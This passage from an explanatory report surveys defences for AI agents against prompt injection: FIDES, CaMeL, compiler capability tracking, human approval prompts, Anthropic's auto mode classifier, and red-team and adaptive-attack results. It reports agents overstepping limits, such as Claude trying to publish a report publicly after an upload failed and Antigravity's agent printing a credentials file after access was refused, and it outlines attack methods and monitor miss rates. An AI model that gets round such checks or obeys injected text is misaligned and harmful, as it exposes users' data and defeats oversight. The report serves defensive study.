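If the result contains any untrusted text, all of it counts as untrusted. The harness then applies two basic rules, which a developer can adapt to each tool. It allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of that action. It allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

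In a simple agent, these rules block almost everything after the first untrusted email. Das and colleagues' strictest memory defence and Zha and Wang's defence against worms have the same drawback. FIDES avoids much of this blocking by storing a tool result in a named variable, as in Willison's design, whenever adding it to the context would make the context less trusted.

Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains before it can choose its next step. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. That answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a developer can write a rule that lets the agent act on it. An attacker can still cause a false yes and supply the details of a fake meeting, but can't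 make the agent email a stranger instead.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES stops private data from flowing directly to places where unauthorised people can read it. However, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still be able to infer something about the data. Preventing that would mean blocking almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

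### Checking the code before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES label data while the agent is working, whereas the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track capabilities. As in Hardy's proposal for the Tymshare compiler, a capability is a key that a program must hold to use something, such as a file or a network connection. Each function's type, a formal description that the compiler checks, lists the capabilities the function can use.

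The harness puts secret data in a wrapper. The agent can run a function on the wrapped data only if that function holds no capabilities, so the function can't write a file or contact a server. If the agent prints the secret, the user sees the text and the agent sees only asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarise a secret document, but the summary stays in the wrapper too.

The researchers tested this with a programming project that had a folder of secrets. They ran 120 trials in which an injection accompanied an ordinary task, and 11 in which the user's own request was malicious. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any.

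The protection didn't make the agents less useful in this test. Claude completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it, though the researchers suspect that time limits distorted the lower figure. MiniMax completed 90% with the wrapper and 88% without it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls lowered MiniMax's score from 43.3% to 41.7%.

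The guarantee covers leaks of data that someone has marked as secret. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or non-Scala programs that the agent starts. An injection can still influence the agent in any way its capabilities allow.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Two papers that propose rival defences, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), also report their own tests of CaMeL on it. The table gives the share of the user's tasks that each agent completed under attack. The percentages are averages over the four environments, except *SecureClaw*'s, which are averages over all its trials.

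| Design and model | Source | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 72% | 152 |
| Simple agent with label rules, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 39% | 0 |
| FIDES with label rules, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | CaMeL's own paper | 72% | 1 of 963 |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL's own paper | 39% | 0 of 963 |
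| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 31% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 37% | 0.4% |
| Capability tracking, o4-mini-high | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | 57% | 1 of 963 |
| Capability tracking, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | 53% | 0 of 963 |

The designs stopped almost every attack. The benchmark recorded one success against capability tracking, even though the agent booked the right hotel. The agent had quoted reviews that recommended another hotel, and the benchmark counted the mention of that hotel's name as a success.

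The zeros for FIDES exclude three attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful. Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting them, partly because the rules permitted some of the actions. They also labelled as untrusted only the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use. A developer wouldn't know in advance where an attacker would write, so they would have to label more data as untrusted, which would probably block more tasks.

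When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks as an ordinary agent, 61% with FIDES's variables, and 50% with both the variables and the rules. So most of the loss came from the variables, which GPT-4o often confused. (The paper's introduction gives the loss from the variables as only 6.3%, which doesn't match its results for GPT-4o.) OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Newer models may do better still.

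CaMeL's results vary too much for a single figure to describe how much it reduces task completion. It completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74% with o4-mini-high. The two rival teams had an interest in showing that their own systems complete more tasks, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test. But in the original paper, CaMeL did about as badly with one of the two models as it did in the rival papers.

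CaMeL also uses more computing power than an undefended agent. In *CapLite* (2026), which tests defences for agents built on small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task and the undefended agent used 28,000, so running CaMeL would cost roughly three times as much. Across 15 models, 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL. Capability tracking adds much less work. The compiler usually checks a piece of code in under a second, and in a test of customer-service tasks, agents had to rewrite 0.3% to 8% of their code because it did not compile.

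### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list that's due today", because the agent doesn't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

Some of these tasks fail under FIDES because the rules are working as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An attacker could have written those instructions, so the harness blocks the payment. The same rule would stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice by itself.

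FIDES's yes-or-no questions are meant for tasks like these, but Costa and colleagues left that feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. A developer can also offer a short list of possible actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and let the quarantined model choose one. This works for requests the developer has foreseen, but listing every step a coding agent might need after reading an error message would be much harder.

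*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on tasks meant to resemble changing, real-world conditions. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that can't complete tasks gives attackers little to exploit. AgentDyn is only one benchmark and its models are old, but a score of zero with all four suggests that the main obstacle is CaMeL's design rather than a weak model.

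### Attackers who give no instructions

An attacker can also exploit a plan without adding anything to it. Suppose the repair shop's program cancels a job if the customer's email asks it to, and otherwise replies with the job's status. Someone who forges a customer's email address can cancel that customer's repair by requesting it. The email contains no hidden command, and the assistant follows its approved program.

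*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans need many branches because nobody knows in advance what will appear. A fake button can lead such an agent into a dangerous branch of its plan, an attack the paper calls "branch steering". The paper tries redundant checks of the screen as a defence.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted data may affect which of the planned branches runs but can't create a new one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this "control-flow integrity" and proposes a stricter standard, "data-flow integrity", under which untrusted data also can't choose the branch or set the security-critical details of an action. A program that has to act on a customer's request can't fully meet the stricter standard, so the repair shop would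 need another check before cancelling a job.

Untrusted text can also distort an agent's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper containing the claim that leading experts regard the paper as the best in its field. Ideally, that claim wouldn't affect the agent's verdict. CaMeL can't ensure this, because its rules apply to tool calls and the agent makes no forbidden call when it writes a flattering review. For the same reason, an assistant that compares suppliers' offers could recommend the offer with the most persuasive false claims.

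Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL treats its tools as trusted. The privileged model reads the tools' descriptions, although it never sees an email. Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day connector carried its injection in a description, so that injection could have influenced the privileged model's plan.

### Labels that spread and rules that people must write

GPT-4o completed 93% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks without rules, but only 20% with rules and no variables. With FIDES it completed 48%, so hiding untrusted text recovers only part of the loss. The agent sometimes triggers restrictions unnecessarily. In one task, it requested a list of all the Slack channels even though the user had named the channel. The list was untrusted, so reading it restricted what the agent could do next.

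A planner that takes the rules into account can avoid some of these mistakes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents one called PRUDENTIA. On the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, it completed more tasks and relied less on human decisions than earlier planners that enforced the same rules but didn't consider them when planning.

CaMeL still requires users to specify security policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Willison says that asking users to think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he finds them difficult himself after two decades in the field.

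Even the simple rule for Bob's file depends on earlier decisions about contacts and file permissions. If the mail program automatically saves every sender as a contact, an attacker can become a trusted recipient by sending one email. Requiring Bob to already have permission to read the file works only if the permissions on the user's files are accurate, and many people have never checked theirs.

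An agent can also make a bad decision without breaking any rules. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the rules allowed the change.

Developers can share some of this work. The reusable part of the Scala system is about 1,000 lines of code, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. Most users would rely on a vendor for sensible defaults, but the vendor can't know which of a user's files Bob may see.

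### Use in products

McKerchar found no such design in mainstream agent products, but some use parts of the idea. Anthropic's web fetch tool checks where an address came from before Claude can open it, which is a narrow version of CaMeL's check on recipients. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy lets a company write access rules that software enforces while the agent runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* says such rules offer little more than access lists. A list can block an email tool, but it can't require that only trusted data determine the recipient.

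Developers can already experiment with two of the full designs. Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial with working code, and the Scala system is open source and connects through MCP to existing agents such as Claude Code. Whoever installs the Scala system also has to remove the agent's ordinary tools for running commands and sending messages, because the agent could use them to bypass the compiler's checks.

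## Autonomy, human approval and automated review

Most commercial agents rely on a person or a second model to approve risky actions as they come up. Few have a planner that never sees an email or a compiler that checks every action. An agent's autonomy depends on how many actions it takes without such checks and how consequential they are. An email assistant that drafts fifty replies for its user to send has little autonomy, while one that pays a single invoice without approval has much more.

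### How autonomy raises the stakes

An autonomous agent reads more for each request. A question about one web page exposes it to only that page, but an agent left to research suppliers overnight may open a thousand. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection that works, the chance of meeting at least one is 0.01% for the single page and about 10% for the thousand (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). For the same reason, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues warn in their report on the public competition with 272,000 injection attempts that even its low success rates matter once agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

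One injection can also steer more steps. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work in which listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrator tasks, but together amount to a ransomware attack. An agent that asks before each step gives its user three chances to notice the attack, although each request may look harmless by itself.

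When something fails, an autonomous agent tries another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent can be just as persistent. When Antigravity's agent was refused access to a file of credentials, it printed the file with a terminal command.

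The harm may also be complete before anyone looks. In most scenarios in the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the user's summary. A log of tool calls would show this, but such logs are long. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

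### What people see when they approve

Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision, preferably by a person, for any agent that has all three properties the rule lists. The protection this provides depends on how well people review the agent's actions.

People asked to approve an agent's actions often have little information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports had both problems). A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In the WhatsApp demonstration,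 the confirmation window pushed the stolen messages out of view.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read at least some of what they are asked to approve. But a user may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

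Other research suggests that people may not review approval requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites studies in which people paid less attention to browser warnings after seeing many of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found less careful review of approval requests among developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary, perhaps because they feel they are already supervising it.

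Many people avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some terminal commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

A more useful approval prompt would describe the effect of an action. Suppose a hijacked email assistant is about to send the user's lowest acceptable price to the attacker. If the approval window shows only a recipient, a subject line and an "Allow" button, the user is likely to click without checking. The user could judge much better if the window also showed that the message quotes a private contract, that the user has never written to this address, and that the instruction to send it came from an incoming email. The harness can show where the instruction came from only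 if it tracks the origin of text, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start, take low-risk actions without asking, ask before taking risky ones and never take certain others. It also recommends checkpoints that let users undo mistakes, an approach that works well for a changed file but poorly for a sent email.

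### Auto mode and 1,053 paid testers

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode, and in October it extended the planned change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, although some kinds of action skip this review. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Another check scans web pages, files and tool results for injections and adds a warning to Claude's context when it finds something suspicious. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

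To compare this with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

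Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers to confirm every command that auto mode allowed would have interrupted them many times and stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 943.

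Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline but not the low starting rate, so showing people fewer prompts would help only a little unless the prompts were also easier to judge.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it. Still, none of this easily explains the large gap between 13.6% and 89%.

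The 89% may be too high for less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode. Anthropic had reported that this version's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. In the paper's test, which used tasks that left it unclear how far the user's permission extended, the miss rate was significantly higher, partly because the classifier did not review every kind of action.

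Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

None of this measures resistance to prompt injection, because the testers' dangerous commands came without any text written to persuade the reviewer. Real attacks usually include such text.

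### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with prompt injections in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

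Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the systems under test. The result therefore measures how well attacks built for one model transfer to others, not what an attacker could achieve by targeting Opus 5 in auto mode until an attack succeeded.

The test is also weaker evidence for auto mode than the headline suggests, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of three models faced 720. The test provides better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of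 that reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of these attacks, so the improvement was not just memorisation. The 7% miss rate is compatible with the Trajectory Labs test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, because there the agent had to obey the injection before the classifier had anything to review.

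Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'", and his colleague Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". An agent in auto mode can still have the full trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so the claim must mean that successful hijacking is now too rare for the combination to matter.

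Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but he noted that it had missed 11% of the planted commands. He also distinguished accidental damage by an agent from prompt injection, which worries him more, whereas the announcement covers the two together. He had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, an allusion to the space shuttle, and said he very much hoped to be wrong. He also described a kind of attack he did not think any version of auto mode could stop.

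Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode. The figure comes from one researcher and covers one attack, but a test that uses attacks built for another model can miss this kind of result.

### How much a zero rules out

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. For 720 attempts,

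*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%.

This treats ten runs of one scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the ten runs may tell us little more than one. If the 72 scenarios are the independent units, the bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%.

Both figures are upper limits, and the right limit for this test probably lies between them. The true rate could be far lower. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

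A low success rate may still be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly. The next table gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

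At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could target one person 100 times or, if any victim will do, send one email to each of 100 people.

Whether real attempts are independent depends on what the attacker varies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a small open model that was very easy to fool. Repeated attempts were close to independent, and the model obeyed at least one of ten in an estimated 99.6% of cases. When the attacker only sent the same text each time, the figure fell to 93.6%. In the public competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts.

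### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the table suggests. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). In the automated attacks, software proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. The defences used special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, or hidden tests that an injected model should fail. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

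On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The paper assumes an attacker with ample computing power and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence score. It justifies these generous conditions on the grounds that it is testing whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that would take. It also concludes that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, which applies to the 720 attempts as well.

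Those defences and models are at least a year old, but two newer studies find the same pattern. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and tested them on seven browser agents. When an injection failed, software revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. Most of the team works at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 cooperating agents as the attacker. The agents shared notes on what had worked and had up to 320 attempts between them for each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request.

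| Test | Target | Fixed attacks or weaker attackers | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Spotlighting, a prompt that marks which text to trust | 1% | Over 95% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% |
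| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon, first 150 attempts | 0% | 13% |

For the two newer studies, the last column gives the share of tasks or scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, not the success rate per attempt. Chen and colleagues' figures show how far off the simple formula can be. GPT-5.5 obeyed 0.49% of the original injections. For 64 independent attempts, the formula gives 27%, but the actual figure was 65% because the attacker improved the injections by revising them. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 73%, but the actual figure was only 31% because no revision worked on many of the tasks.

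Most of these successes only changed what the agent told its user. Attacks meant to make an unauthorised change in an application succeeded in 8% of targeted tasks for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5. Those results are much better for defenders, although even 8% is a good success rate for an attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues' results depend heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for the first 150 attempts when three weaker Gemini models were attacking, so tests with those models alone would have given it a perfect score over that range. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios for 150 attempts and in 66% for the full budget. The three open models in the study, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted attacks in only 1% of scenarios by the end.

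These tests probably overstate the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the model, and a model may agree to a harmless action but refuse a harmful one. A smaller test used those defences, malicious goals and a limit of 25 attempts. In that test, a variant of the attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

The attacker's persistence also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 500-round campaigns in which an attacker tried to extract secrets through a chat. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for about 250 rounds and then collapsed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have missed the failure. A filter on the model's output, however, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*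 (2026) similarly found that a hand-made adaptive attack did no better than a standard one against rules enforced outside the model.

A real attacker has some of these advantages. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and practise on their own copy before sending anything to a victim. But the attacker wouldn't know the victim's files, settings or request, and would usually learn nothing from an email that fails.

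### Guarantees or tolerances

In September 2025 The Economist proposed that AI developers think like Victorian engineers, who could not be sure of the quality of their iron and so built in more strength than they needed. On this view, no layer of protection has to be perfect if there are enough layers. Willison mostly agreed about building software on language models, but not about security, where he thinks an attacker can find even a 1% gap.

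The disagreement is about whether failures are independent. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. If every attack that fools the first check also fools the second, the second adds nothing. Misses may be related because an attacker looks for a message that gets past every check. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that its attacks still worked when several detectors protected the same model.

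Checks can share blind spots even without an attacker. In Anthropic's study, testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. 10.4% of the commands got past both, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their misses were unrelated (0.864 × 0.110).

Layers help against attackers who make little effort. In their original form, the injections that Chen and colleagues found on live websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. A separate reviewer can also catch what the working agent misses. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when its only job was to look for one. But reviewers also flag harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model at this job, flagged about 14–15% of them. At that rate, an agent that reads a hundred harmless pages would have to skip about fourteen or ask its user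 about each. A small detector that the team trained for the purpose flagged 1–7%.

Designs that offer guarantees instead of relying on detection complete fewer tasks and prevent only the harms their rules describe. Someone who insists on a guarantee for every action will get an agent that does very little, and may go back to approving prompts by hand, which, judging by Anthropic's evidence, is much worse than auto mode.

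The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose an assistant can pay invoices of up to $50 each and follows 1% of injected instructions. An attacker who makes 100 attempts can expect one payment of at most $50, and the user might reasonably accept that risk in return for the time saved. This estimate holds because ordinary software enforces the $50 limit whatever the model does. Access to a mailbox has no such limit, so a single successful injection may let an attacker copy everything in it.

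Anthropic similarly says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own study, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the review is of a different kind. An engineer who takes time to examine one planned change, with its effects written out, has a better chance of noticing a problem than a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of a session, though the study did not test this.
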